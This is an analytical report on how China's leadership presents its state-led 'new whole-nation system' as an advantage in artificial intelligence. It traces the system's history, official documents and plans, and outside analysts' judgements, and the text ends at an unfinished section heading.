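# How China's leadership presents its state-led "whole-nation system" as an advantage in AI

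## What the "new whole-nation system" is

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*) is the Chinese Communist Party's name for organising research around technologies that its leadership considers vital to the country. Ministries, state laboratories, universities and companies work on these technologies together, in an economy where firms still compete for customers. Xi Jinping, who has led the Party since 2012, presents the system as an advantage of China's political system and has extended the argument to artificial intelligence.

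Translators have not settled on an English version of the six-character Chinese term. Xinhua, the state news agency, used "a new system for mobilizing the resources nationwide" in *Xi stresses improving system for achieving breakthroughs in core technologies* (2022). American academics tend to write "new-style whole-of-nation system". Johnson chose "new national system" in *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* and noted another version, "new structure for leveraging national capabilities".

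### The bomb and the satellite

The last four characters, *juguo tizhi* or "whole-nation system", are older than the policy. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to classical Chinese and reads it as implying that the individual is subordinate to the nation. Chinese officials also use it for the state programme that selects Olympic athletes. In science policy, the model is the Mao-era weapons programme "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which developed the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, and China's first satellite and the missile that launched it.

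China began this work in the 1950s and lost its main source of foreign expertise when it broke with the Soviet Union. In 1962 the Party set up a Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai, who reported directly to Mao Zedong and a few other top Party leaders. The commission coordinated 26 ministries and some 900 other organisations. It could take the best scientists and the scarcest equipment from wherever they were, and it made teams from rival bureaucracies work toward a single goal. China carried out the successful tests between 1964 and 1970.

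Cheung (2025) explains in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* that the programme was narrow because China, poor and recovering from war, could afford only a few projects, and nearly all the money went to weapons that would deter an attack. He adds that the inventiveness seems not to have extended to production, since China produced few of the weapons it had designed. This makes the programme a limited precedent, because a bomb programme needs only a small number of working devices and has no customers to please.

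Party leaders returned to the method twice more before Xi, once after Western countries cut off technology in 1989 and again after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

This record gave rise to the claim that socialism is good at "concentrating resources on major tasks" (*jizhong liliang ban dashi*), meaning that it can gather people and money for large national projects better than other systems can. In 2016, Xi told leading scientists and engineers that this ability was China's greatest advantage and a "magic weapon". Chinese scholars often argue from the same successful projects. In *China's slow path towards science and technology leadership*, von Carnap cites several who credit the bombs and the later lunar missions to Party leadership and conclude that future success depends on it too.

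### What "new" adds

Mao's planners could order a factory to make a part, but today's leaders govern an economy in which private companies employ many of the engineers they need. Much of what is new about the "new whole-nation system" follows from this change. *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (Naughton, Xiao and Xu, 2024) compares the old and new systems. The old system served a handful of defence projects, while the new one serves a long and growing list of core technologies whose foreign supply could be cut off, such as advanced chips and basic software, along with fields where China hopes to lead. Secrecy has loosened somewhat because the projects need civilian scientists and contacts abroad. The old system's commission gave orders, whereas the new system relies heavily on contracts, long-term supply agreements and rewards for hitting targets.

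The authorities treat most details as classified, so outsiders have had to piece together how the system works from scattered Chinese descriptions. According to Naughton and Cheung's group, a project begins when the government sets a target, usually a finished product. Officials make one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation gathers a consortium of laboratories, universities and companies, divides up the work and signs contracts for each part of it. Sometimes the government instead publishes a technical problem and invites anyone to propose a solution.

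Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau finds the Olympics a useful comparison in a brief for IGCC and MERICS, two research institutes that follow Chinese technology policy. China's sports authorities let athletes compete at the grassroots, select the promising ones and judge the programme by its results against foreign competitors. Industrial officials have no equivalent of a medal table, so they judge results by export sales.

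Official texts give "enterprises" the leading role in innovation. In Chinese, the word covers state-owned companies as well as private ones, so a consortium led by either counts as enterprise-led. One consortium that Naughton and colleagues examined makes devices from gallium nitride, a semiconductor material used in 5G base stations and military equipment. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company, dominates it. Of the 21 participants, 11 are enterprises, and only two of those are private. By contrast, the phone maker Xiaomi, a private firm, leads more than 40 partners in a consortium on smart manufacturing.

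Some Chinese policy researchers want to limit where the system is used. Li Zhe, of a science policy research academy, has argued that it suits core technologies of strategic importance but generally does not suit open-ended basic research or innovation for market competition. Much of the work in AI falls into those last two categories.

### How the phrase reached the top

The term was in use by 2011, although Asia Times reported in 2022 that Xi first proposed it at a Party meeting in October 2019. In 2011 the science ministry held a seminar in Shanghai on using a "new" whole-nation system to speed up 16 state megaprojects, large research programmes that ran from 2006 to 2020. In 2012, before Xi took over the Party, its Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, used the phrase in a joint policy document, *关于深化科技体制改革加快国家创新体系建设的意见* ("opinions" on reforming how China manages science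 and building up its capacity to innovate). They called for a whole-nation system "under the conditions of a socialist market economy" that would use both the power to concentrate resources and the market's role in allocating them. Xi later gave this idea a higher political status and applied it more widely.

The new whole-nation system gained higher official status in October 2019, at the Fourth Plenum. A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee, the few hundred senior officials who formally lead the Party between its five-yearly congresses, and its decisions bind the whole government. Washington had begun restricting technology exports to China the year before. The CCP Central Committee's *Decision of the Fourth Plenum of the 19th Central Committee* (2019) covers subjects ranging from the army to pensions. It lists "concentrating our forces on major tasks" as part of one of 13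 advantages of the Chinese system. Much later, in a passage on science, the Committee pledged to build a new whole-nation system for breakthroughs in core technologies. The English translation omits "whole-nation" and says only "a new system of key core technology research", so English readers can easily miss the pledge.

### The design of September 2022

On 6 September 2022 Xi chaired a meeting of the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, a Party body that approves major policy changes. The meeting adopted five documents, including a guideline on the new whole-nation system. The public knows the guideline mainly through the readout, the official summary of the closed meeting. The fullest version of the readout is Xinhua's Chinese-language *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十七次会议强调* (2022).

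The design starts with the Party's central leadership, which is to exercise "centralised and unified" control and build an authoritative system for making decisions and giving orders. Ministries and laboratories therefore do not set priorities, although they may well advise on them.

The leadership is then to choose a limited number of areas and tasks that bear on industry, the economy and national security, and to decide where in each a breakthrough is most likely. The commission asked for work on technologies in which China could move first and on basic research that will shape later development. It named no field, and the readout does not mention AI. Asia Times reported that Chinese media guessed it meant semiconductors and aerospace. The emphasis on moving first is a little misleading about what happens in practice, since Naughton and colleagues judge that many of the projects are meant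 to replace imports that an embargo could stop.

Once the leadership has chosen, institutions have to work together. The readout calls for an organisation that directs researchers and money efficiently and connects different fields and disciplines. This addresses a common complaint among Chinese policy scholars that the country's research forces are scattered and poorly connected. Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has argued that only government has the political authority to bring them together, because core technologies involve industrial production as well as research.

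The last element pairs an "effective market" with an "active government". Companies are to be the main source of technological innovation, while ministries are to change how they manage science and provide a good environment for it. Xinhua's summary gives no rule for resolving conflicts between the two. For instance, a phone maker may want the best foreign chip at the lowest price, while the state wants it to buy a weaker domestic one so that the domestic supplier can improve. Because the system puts the Party's central leadership in command, the state would probably prevail when it cares enough about the outcome.

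Outsiders cannot check such points against the guideline itself. Asia Times reported that week that the authorities had not released the full text, and none appears to have come out since. Naughton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that only excerpts were available. They quote a longer definition, with lines on "bottleneck" areas and the use of China's vast domestic market that are absent from Xinhua's readout. Any budget, list of fields or assignment of responsibility in the guideline remains unknown.

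### The Central Science and Technology Commission

Six months later, in March 2023, the leadership set up the Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the system, as part of a wider reorganisation of Party and government. Until then the State Council had been responsible for the overall design of science policy, through several coordinating groups. The new commission absorbed those groups, which moved the responsibility to the Party. It also has more power than they had, because it can make policy and issue regulations in its own name.

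Its formal tasks are to strengthen Party leadership over science, deliberate on national strategy, decide on major research projects, and direct the national laboratories and joint civilian and military research. Naughton and colleagues see it as a fourth version of Zhou Enlai's commission. Cheung agrees that the two are similar but points out that the system it oversees is now far larger, more commercial and more closely connected to the rest of the world.

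The commission works largely out of public view. It did not announce its members at first, and in 2023 Naughton and colleagues expected Xi to chair it. In June 2024 it emerged that the director was Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who trained as a materials scientist and spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Cheung thinks Xi still has the final say, because the commission answers to him as Party leader. The commission had met in full session three times by early 2024, and more than ten provinces had set up matching commissions by mid-2024.

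The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as its secretariat. In the reorganisation, the ministry lost some work, including the supervision of high-technology industrial zones, and gained one entirely new job, managing the new whole-nation system. Before the reform it had 364 authorised posts, or more than 1,000 staff including its affiliated bodies. Cheung considers the double workload a huge challenge but expects the ministry to cope.

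### The 2024 plenum and new quality productive forces

In 2019 and 2022 the Party tied the system to breakthroughs in core technologies, but in July 2024 the Third Plenum gave it a broader scope. The CPC Central Committee's *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024) places the system at the start of its section on education, science and talent, with the aim of raising "the overall performance of our country's innovation system". The Committee also promised to support capable private companies in leading national technology projects and to open more state research facilities to them.

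The same resolution gives prominence to a second phrase, "new quality productive forces", which Xi introduced in September 2023 on a visit to Heilongjiang, a province in China's industrial north-east. He defined it more fully in January 2024 at a Politburo study session, where China's top leaders hear an expert lecture and then Xi's view. "Productive forces" is a Marxist term for the workers, tools and materials a society uses to produce things. In Xi's account, the new forces grow out of advanced technology and innovation and break with the older path of growth, which added ever more labour and capital. Their main sign is a large rise in total factor productivity, meaning that the economy gets more output from the same labour and capital.

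"New quality productive forces" are an economic goal, and the "new whole-nation system" is a way of organising research toward it. Chinese theorists put this relationship in Marxist terms. In *以进一步全面深化改革健全新型举国体制的路径探析*, an article on how to improve the system, Wang and Li (2024) class it as part of the "superstructure", the political institutions that have to suit the economy beneath them. They quote Xi's remark that new productive forces require new relations of production to match. The national plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, makes the same connection more plainly. Its part on technological self-reliance includes the task of leading the development of new quality productive forces, and opens with a chapter on original innovation and core technologies.

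The method can still work against the goal. A domestic chip that works as well as an imported one but costs twice as much counts as a breakthrough for the new whole-nation system, yet it makes every firm that has to buy it less productive. Naughton, Xiao and Xu, who translate Xi's newer phrase as "new productivity boosters", saw it as a sign that planners had pursued security and technology for their own sake and needed reminding what innovation is for. They called it a subtle shift and doubted that it meant a change of direction. The Party's proposal for the 2026–2030 plan, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, supports their doubt so far, since it calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields that include integrated circuits and basic software.

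## What Xi and official documents claim for AI

Xi applied the new whole-nation system to AI on 25 April 2025, at a Politburo study session on how to develop and regulate the technology.

### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in October 2018. This time the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer-vision specialist from Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, Party staff work with the lecturer before these sessions to fit the talk to the leader's priorities, and it can go through up to three dress rehearsals. Xi's closing remarks are therefore a considered statement of his views, and ministries sometimes cite such remarks in later policies.

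Xinhua mentioned the new whole-nation system in the opening paragraph of its readout. Xi told the Politburo to make full use of the system's advantages, persist in self-reliance and emphasise practical uses. He credited the Party's central leadership with the progress so far, which he called a "leap" in China's overall AI strength, but conceded that China still had weak points in basic theory and core technologies.

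Many English readers will have missed that concession because it is absent from Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That version goes straight from the leap to an instruction to "face disparities head-on". The omission looks accidental, since the instruction refers to disparities that only the missing sentence mentions. The sentence does appear in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But that version wrongly describes the innovation system Xi wants as "industry-led", where the Chinese has "led by enterprises". English readers therefore need both translations to see the weakness Xi admitted and the leading role he gave to companies.

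Xi proposed to address the weak points by concentrating resources on high-end chips and basic software, meaning the operating systems and programming tools that other software depends on. He wanted these to form a single foundation for AI under China's control.

Chips are probably the strongest argument for the new whole-nation system, although the readout does not explain why. Making domestic chips that rival the best foreign ones requires progress in design, materials, manufacturing equipment and software at roughly the same time. No single company earns enough from the result to pay for all of it, and each supplier has reason to wait until the others succeed. A government can reduce that risk by setting one goal for all of them and guaranteeing the first orders.

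Xi began his discussion of the use of AI with four strengths China already has: abundant data, a complete industrial system, many settings in which to apply AI, and an enormous market. The idea is that a country with factories of nearly every kind can try AI in all of them. Each trial produces data and experience for the next version, and a large market lets the developer spread its costs over many customers.

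Companies would lead this work with universities, research institutes and the eventual users. The state would support them through intellectual property rules, tax policy, public spending, government procurement, access to state facilities and better financing. Procurement matters most to new suppliers, because early public purchases give them income and a chance to fix faults in their products. Xi also asked for coordinated building of computing centres, wider data sharing and AI education at every level of schooling.

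Xi also called the risks of AI unprecedented, and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. So in his account, the state directs work on the core technologies, helps companies spread AI through the economy and keeps the technology under control.

### AI Plus

AI Plus is the government's programme for spreading AI. Huanqiu, a state-run news site, reported that the programme first appeared in the 2024 Government Work Report, the premier's annual address to the legislature, and that the government promised to continue it in the 2025 report. On 26 August 2025, the government released the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which added numerical targets. Chinese policy papers of this type are called "opinions", but in practice they are instructions, and this one is addressed to every province and ministry.

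The opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, government, and international cooperation. They set goals for three dates.

| By | Adoption of new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and similar products | Other goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70% | Wide and deep integration of AI in the six areas; fast growth in the core industries of the "intelligent economy"; a clearly larger role for AI in public governance; a better system for open cooperation |
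| 2030 | Over 90% | AI supports "high-quality development" across the board; the intelligent economy becomes an important source of growth; wide access to the technology and its benefits |
| 2035 | No figure | China fully enters a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

The two percentages are imprecise. The Chinese text sets an adoption rate (*yingyong pujilü*) without a denominator, so the 70% could refer to people, households, companies or devices. "Smart terminals" is also a broad category, which in Huanqiu's summary of the opinions includes connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearable devices. On some readings, people replacing old phones as usual would take China much of the way to the target, even if factories and hospitals worked much as before.

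In its statement of aims, the State Council based the programme on three of Xi's four strengths (data, industry and settings for using AI) and did not mention the new whole-nation system. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, likewise argued that China's full range of industries and huge market offer many openings to spread AI and find new uses for it, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. The agency also acknowledged that people disagree about what AI can do, that suppliers and users do not connect well, and that the "last mile" of putting AI to work remains difficult.

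The political system matters when lower levels of government carry out the programme. In July 2026 the government of Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, adopted the 90% figure as its own target for 2030 and added a goal of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of its intelligent economy. In April the education ministry and four other agencies had issued a plan for AI in education, under which the state will organise the development of large AI models for each stage of schooling. One stated reason is to avoid waste and low-level duplication. This applies the official argument for coordination to schools, that one well-funded effort should serve them better than hundreds of weak ones. The saving depends on the state backing a good model, since schools would have fewer alternatives if it chose badly.

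### The plan for 2026 to 2030

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. The text is in Beijing Institute of Technology's *2026 年 4 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), a collection of study material for Party members. The plan's first chapter lists four national advantages, in this order: the political system, the very large market, the complete industrial system and the supply of talent. A few lines later the planners concede that strong supply alongside weak demand is a prominent problem. That weakens the claim about the market, because although China has a great many potential users of AI, companies that struggle to sell their own products may have little to spend on it.

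In its eighth chapter, on original innovation and core technologies, the plan promises to improve the new whole-nation system. It keeps the "extraordinary measures" of the Party's earlier proposal and applies them to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on that list but appears in the chapter's next section, alongside quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, as a frontier field in which China wants breakthroughs in basic theory and underlying technology.

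The methods combine central direction with competition. The government will use a special mechanism to assign skilled people to major tasks. Under what officials call "horse racing", several teams work on the same problem. The government will also try withholding some funding until a team produces results. The planners want combined public and private spending on research and development to grow by an average of at least 7% a year.

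The plan's tenth chapter promises companies more say in national decisions on technology, and it promises those that lead state projects more freedom to choose their technical approach, partners and use of funds. Elsewhere, the plan repeats the 2024 plenum's promise to capable private companies. If ministries keep these promises, the people closest to the engineering will make more of the decisions, though Party leaders will still choose the national priorities.

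Three later chapters deal directly with AI and data and give the state many jobs, though they never use the phrase "new whole-nation system". Officials will study whether to build very large computing clusters for AI. They will also monitor and allocate computing power across the country, and locate computing centres together with supplies of green electricity. Public bodies may buy or rent computing services, and small companies should get them more cheaply. The planners also want developers of models, chips, cloud services and applications to work together, and they include a line on exploring paths to artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Their larger aim is to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial use.

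The introduction to these chapters again names data, industry and settings for using AI as the strengths to build on. The plan therefore contains two arguments, that the political system can secure the core technologies and that China's size and industry can spread AI through the economy. Xi combined them at the study session, but the planners mostly keep them separate.

### Xi in 2026

Xi made the broader case for the political system in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders on 20 January 2026. Qiushi, the Party's main journal, published the text on 30 April. Xi called five-year plans an important political advantage because they turn the Party's positions into the will of the state, help concentrate resources on major tasks, allow the leadership to think strategically about the long term, and keep policy on the same course. He said large projects planned this way finish on schedule.

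Xi's evidence was China's rise from a poor agricultural country to the world's second-largest economy over 14 five-year plans. Those plans cover both Mao's command economy and the market reforms that followed, so the record cannot show how much of the growth came from planning.

Xi mentions AI only briefly in the speech, as an example of a technology that is changing how people produce, live, learn and work while bringing hidden dangers. His warning about developing new quality productive forces is more directly relevant to AI. He told officials not to all rush in together, follow fashions or throw away the strengths of traditional industries. He complained that some local plans ignored real conditions and that each level of government raised the targets it received from the one above. He also asked officials to weigh the costs of new infrastructure against the returns.

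The warning and the praise concern the same mechanism. When national leaders name a priority, every province immediately knows what will please them. This can bring a great deal of money to a neglected technology within a few years, but it can also leave many provinces with similar industrial parks and too few customers. Xi treated the rush as a fault in officials' conduct that better planning and discipline could correct, while a critic would say it is inherent in the method.

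Ten days later Xi led another study session, on "future industries". The five-year plan uses this term for fields such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and "embodied intelligence", which is AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) records that Xi again asked for full use of the new whole-nation system's advantages. But he also said that step-by-step breakthroughs by companies drive the rise of many future industries. He said that industry should pose the questions and scientists should answer them, and that the state should help because these industries take a long time to mature and carry high market risks.

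This claim is more modest than the one the bomb programme inspired. The government no longer has to know in advance which product will succeed, as long as it sustains research and financing while companies find out. The system's contribution also becomes harder to identify. If a private company succeeds after years of its own work, with some tax relief and a state laboratory nearby, supporters of the system and of the market can both claim credit.

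At a State Council study session on AI on 11 February, Premier Li Qiang urged better coordination of key resources, including data, computing power and electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Large AI models need all of these together, and a data centre can't run at full capacity without enough electricity. A government that can plan power lines and computing centres jointly can therefore help, whether or not it is good at choosing models.

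At a meeting on basic research in Shanghai on 30 April, Xi returned to the weakness in basic theory that he had conceded a year earlier. He said that global competition in technology was focusing more on basic and frontier fields. According to Xinhua, he called for stronger planning from the top, a gradually larger share of research money for basic science, and an environment that tolerates failure. Xinhua's account does not mention the new whole-nation system. One omission proves little, but long-term funding and tolerance of failure differ from setting a target and organising a consortium to reach it.

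### The version for foreign audiences

In July 2026 Xi gave the opening address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the event a crucial venue for Beijing to offer an alternative model of global AI development. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) attributed China's approach to the "interplay between an efficient market and a well-functioning government". He also mentioned AI Plus and a "healthy ecosystem", and put the core industries of the intelligent economy at more than a trillion yuan.

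Xi did not mention the new whole-nation system in the speech, nor self-reliance, high-end chips or China's weak points. He spoke in favor of open source and shared technology, and said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo performance.

In the Chinese text, the market-and-government pair is *youxiao shichang* and *youwei zhengfu*, the same terms the Party used in its 2022 design for the new whole-nation system. The pair is also a guiding principle of the five-year plan. Xi left out the other part of the design, central direction by the Party, when addressing his foreign guests. This was partly because the conference was about global governance. There may also have been a diplomatic reason, since foreign governments that already worry about Chinese subsidies and technological rivalry would hardly welcome a speech about national mobilisation.

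### The argument step by step

None of these texts sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, they support a version with six premises:

1. AI is a strategic technology, and countries that lead in it will gain economically and in security. (About AI.)
2. Leading requires control of core technologies, such as chips and basic software, and wide use of AI across the economy. (About AI.)
3. The Party can choose a few vital technologies, gather people and money behind them, and continue for many years. (About the political system.)
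4. China has abundant data, nearly every kind of industry, many settings for use and an enormous market. (About size and industry.)
5. Competing companies can turn these strengths into products, if the state helps with long-term research, finance, computing power and early orders. (About companies, with help from the political system.)
6. The Party can make the state's efforts and the companies' efforts serve the same national goals, and can do so better than rival systems can. (About the political system.)

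The conclusion is that China's political system gives it an advantage in AI.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the fourth premise, which has the least to do with the Party's methods. China would have over a billion people and a vast market under many kinds of government. Defenders of the system can fairly reply that decades of state policy helped build the industrial base, and that officials can open hospitals, roads and public records to AI companies. Still, widespread use of AI in China would not by itself show that the new whole-nation system works, because a large industrial country might have adopted AI as widely without it.

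The third premise can be tested most clearly in chips and basic software, because Xi named both as targets for concentrated effort. In April 2025 he conceded that a gap remained, so the advantage had not yet been achieved in the field where the political system matters most. This does not refute the premise, because he presented the system as the way to close the gap.

The official texts give the least support to the sixth premise. Showing an advantage requires comparing China with countries that rely more on private investment and less on central direction. Xi told officials in January that the international community widely praises China's system of planning, but he did not make that comparison.

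## How outside analysts judge the claim

Outside analysts have compared China's system with others, which Xi did not do, and they disagree about the result. Sceptics think the Chinese state has trouble turning research into products, while others see mobilisation as a serious strength. Analysts who take a middle position think the state helps most by building power plants and computing centres and letting companies compete. Most outside analysts rely on policy documents, with some case studies and industry figures, so they know more about what Beijing intends than about the effects of its methods.

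### From laboratory to factory

*Whole-of-Nation Innovation* (Groenewegen-Lau, 2024) raises the most detailed doubts. It examines what Chinese officials call the "two layers" problem, the gap between research institutions and industry. China's researchers produce a growing share of the world's most-cited papers and patents, but total factor productivity has not grown to match. Groenewegen-Lau infers that much of the research has little to do with what industry needs. Companies avoid risky basic research because they see it as the state's job, especially in strategic sectors.

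He describes invention as going from zero to one, and mass production as going from one to 100. China does well near both ends of that range and badly around one, where a working invention has to become a product. Chinese search, online shopping and ride-hailing companies started by adapting American models. Makers of solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones won world markets with ideas and components that others had pioneered. The inference from productivity is rather weak, since wasteful investment can also hold productivity down, but the examples are hard to dismiss.

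Groenewegen-Lau also doubts that Beijing concentrates its resources. Naughton, Xiao and Xu identified about 50 priority technologies, which he considers far too many, and he found no clear ranking in data on research funding, investment, publications and patents. The leadership may have a shorter list that it keeps secret. He adds that the state often asks its most conservative institutions, such as military organisations and state-owned enterprises, to organise innovation.

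He credits earlier state megaprojects with the BeiDou satellite navigation system, Huawei's 5G and the C919 airliner, and he thinks Beijing is much better at directing industry than at connecting research to industry.

In *The new whole state system*, Zhang and Lan (2023) studied technology companies owned by Tsinghua University in Beijing. They found that the state, under foreign pressure, tried to graft a centralised innovation system onto decentralised government, first under Mao and again from the mid-2000s. The later attempt relied on financial investment and on mixing state and private business. They call China's success uneven and warn against treating the Chinese state as a unified actor.

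The university held 51% of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, according to Yole Group's *Tsinghua Unigroup restructuring receives go ahead from court*. Under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup spent billions on chip companies but also went into real estate and online gambling, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*. The group defaulted on its bonds in late 2020, and in 2022 a vehicle controlled by two investment firms and several state-affiliated funds took it over.

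A court convicted Zhao of embezzlement and other crimes in 2025. Caixin Global's *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence* (2025) puts the losses from his dealings at more than 1.4 billion yuan. Investors in $449 million of Unigroup's foreign bonds settled for 66% of their principal in February 2026, according to Kirkland & Ellis's *Kirkland Advises Ad Hoc Committee of Bondholders on the Successful Restructuring* (2026).

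A state university owned most of Unigroup, and for years nobody stopped this supposed national champion in chips from borrowing to buy unrelated businesses. Defenders of the system can blame one dishonest chairman, but central leaders can name a priority without controlling how the people below them spend the money. The chip effort outlived the conglomerate, since the rescue plan moved Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory chip maker that Unigroup had backed, to an investment group in Hubei province.

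The official reply is that companies now lead. According to Johnson, Party theorists describe them as joint creators of national strategy, and in January 2026 Xi said that industry should pose the questions for scientists to answer. Ben Murphy of CSET is not convinced that this change has happened yet. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), he read the new five-year plan's long passage on companies as a tacit admission that the mismatch between research and industry is getting worse. He also noted unresolved practical questions, such as who decides which companies receive data from state-funded projects.

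The two-layers problem may matter less in AI than in most fields, because companies that build large AI models do much of the research themselves. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, became famous in early 2025 for a model that competed with the best American ones. Groenewegen-Lau writes in *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model* that DeepSeek and five other celebrated Hangzhou start-ups benefited from innovation policy but did not grow out of state procurement or "government guidance funds", which invest public and private money in strategic industries. DeepSeek's money came mainly from its founder's hedge fund. Lawfare sees a larger role for state finance in the industry as a whole and describes guidance funds as one of Beijing's main tools for bringing capital into AI.

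Groenewegen-Lau worries about how the next DeepSeek will be funded. Venture capital investment in China fell by 32% in 2024, to $33 billion, compared with $178 billion in the United States. State funds and state-owned enterprises are filling the gap, and he expects them to choose projects for political reasons. When Xi asked in 2024 why China had fewer new "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, one online reply blamed Xi himself.

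### Building the stage

According to an official slogan, the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, considers this a fair description of how China develops AI. She calls the state's part "infrastructural statecraft" and the competition built on it "managed pluralism".

Yu starts with energy. Planners site large groups of data centres together with wind and solar bases in the north-west, nuclear plants on the coast and upgraded coal plants in the centre. Since 2022 a national project called "East Data, West Computing" has put computing hubs in provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, where land and electricity are cheap. The state uses procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance to guarantee some demand for chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, though imported chips still dominate at the high end. It also steers university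 places and funding toward computing and engineering, and has brought AI into schools.

The chip policy fits the slogan least well, because by reserving customers for domestic suppliers, the government also decides which companies can compete. Talent is a less secure asset than Yu suggests when she calls it China's "ultimate trump card". She reports that half of the world's top AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, but many of them work for American companies.

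Yang and Zhang (2026) prefer to compare the government to a platform company, because it structures a market so that intense competition between firms makes the country more capable. They point out that private companies lead in many of China's most dynamic sectors, including electric vehicles, batteries and AI.

In DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says she thinks advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up. The state can, however, make better use of the chips China has by sending work to data centres with spare capacity. Part of this task is fixing the results of an earlier official push, in which local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often with little thought for electricity supply or demand.

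If Schaefer is right, the official argument is wrong about where the state can still help. Xi presented chips as the task for concentrated national effort, whereas she thinks the state is now useful only for managing infrastructure.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, found a similar division of labour in Xi's remarks of April 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum* on that study session, she wrote that the government offers organisation and resources but accepts that the market delivers the breakthroughs. She thinks Beijing expects to win through adoption rather than in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Part of her evidence is that after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the government worked on wider access to data and computing power instead of putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies.

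Loke's reading fits AI models better than chips. Johnson (2025) goes further in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, arguing that the leadership wants both adoption and AGI. The 2017 national AI plan already included theory for general AI among its research aims. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an institute devoted to AGI, and by April 2025 Shanghai had a programme covering several branches of AGI. Johnson says the state expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply the breakthroughs.

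Johnson's documents show that AGI has official supporters. They are weaker evidence that AGI is a top priority, since Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI and Johnson has to argue that the speech presupposed it. The latest five-year plan has only one line on AGI.

### Mobilisation as a strength

Cheung gives central mobilisation more credit than most analysts do. In what he calls China's "Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation" model, the Party sets the direction and mobilises people and money from a very large economy. Most of Mao's scientists copied foreign inventions, but Xi also demands original ones.

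The whole-nation system works mainly through consortia that carry out national projects. Cheung counts two dozen at the central level, led by large state-owned enterprises, in fields such as industrial software, advanced materials and networks of computing power. Thousands more exist in the provinces, mostly formed by local organisations for commercial reasons.

Cheung's best evidence comes from defence. China displayed new missiles, laser weapons and uncrewed aircraft at a military parade in September 2025, and he attributes the range of weapons directly to years of close attention from Xi. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) reports that a team of Chinese defence researchers similarly called the new whole-nation system an effective way to advance their field. But the state is the customer for these weapons, as it was for the bomb programme, and a parade cannot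 show how well they work in battle.

Cheung's civilian evidence is more mixed. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 technologies that other countries controlled, and by 2023 Chinese media counted only 14 of them as still unsolved. But a Chinese assessment from 2023 forecast that in 2030 China would lag the world's leaders in the five sectors where its gap had been widest, which include integrated circuits, operating systems and industrial software. Xi had asked for concentrated effort on much the same things for AI. Cheung also estimates that China had more than 70 large scientific facilities by 2025, the most of any country, but says only a handful are world-class.

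He concludes that China is still far behind the United States overall. He sees it starting to catch up in nuclear fusion, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing, but he does not list AI. He expects the coming decade to be decisive and fears that American cuts to research funding will help China. This is more a warning about where the system is heading than a finding that it already works better.

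Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California and co-author of the comparison with a platform company, made a narrower case in DigiChina's forum in March 2026. She wrote that once China's leaders decide a sector is strategic, the country's hierarchy can align legislation, official approval and local trials more quickly. Her example was driverless taxis, which had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States, although American companies such as Waymo had begun testing years earlier.

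This is a direct comparison with a rival system, but it covers only one technology, and the number of cities depends on permission as well as technical skill. Zhang does not say that China regulates better. She notes that slower democratic procedures can protect liberty and safety, and that sudden changes in Chinese regulation have frightened investors.

### Why Xi spoke in April 2025

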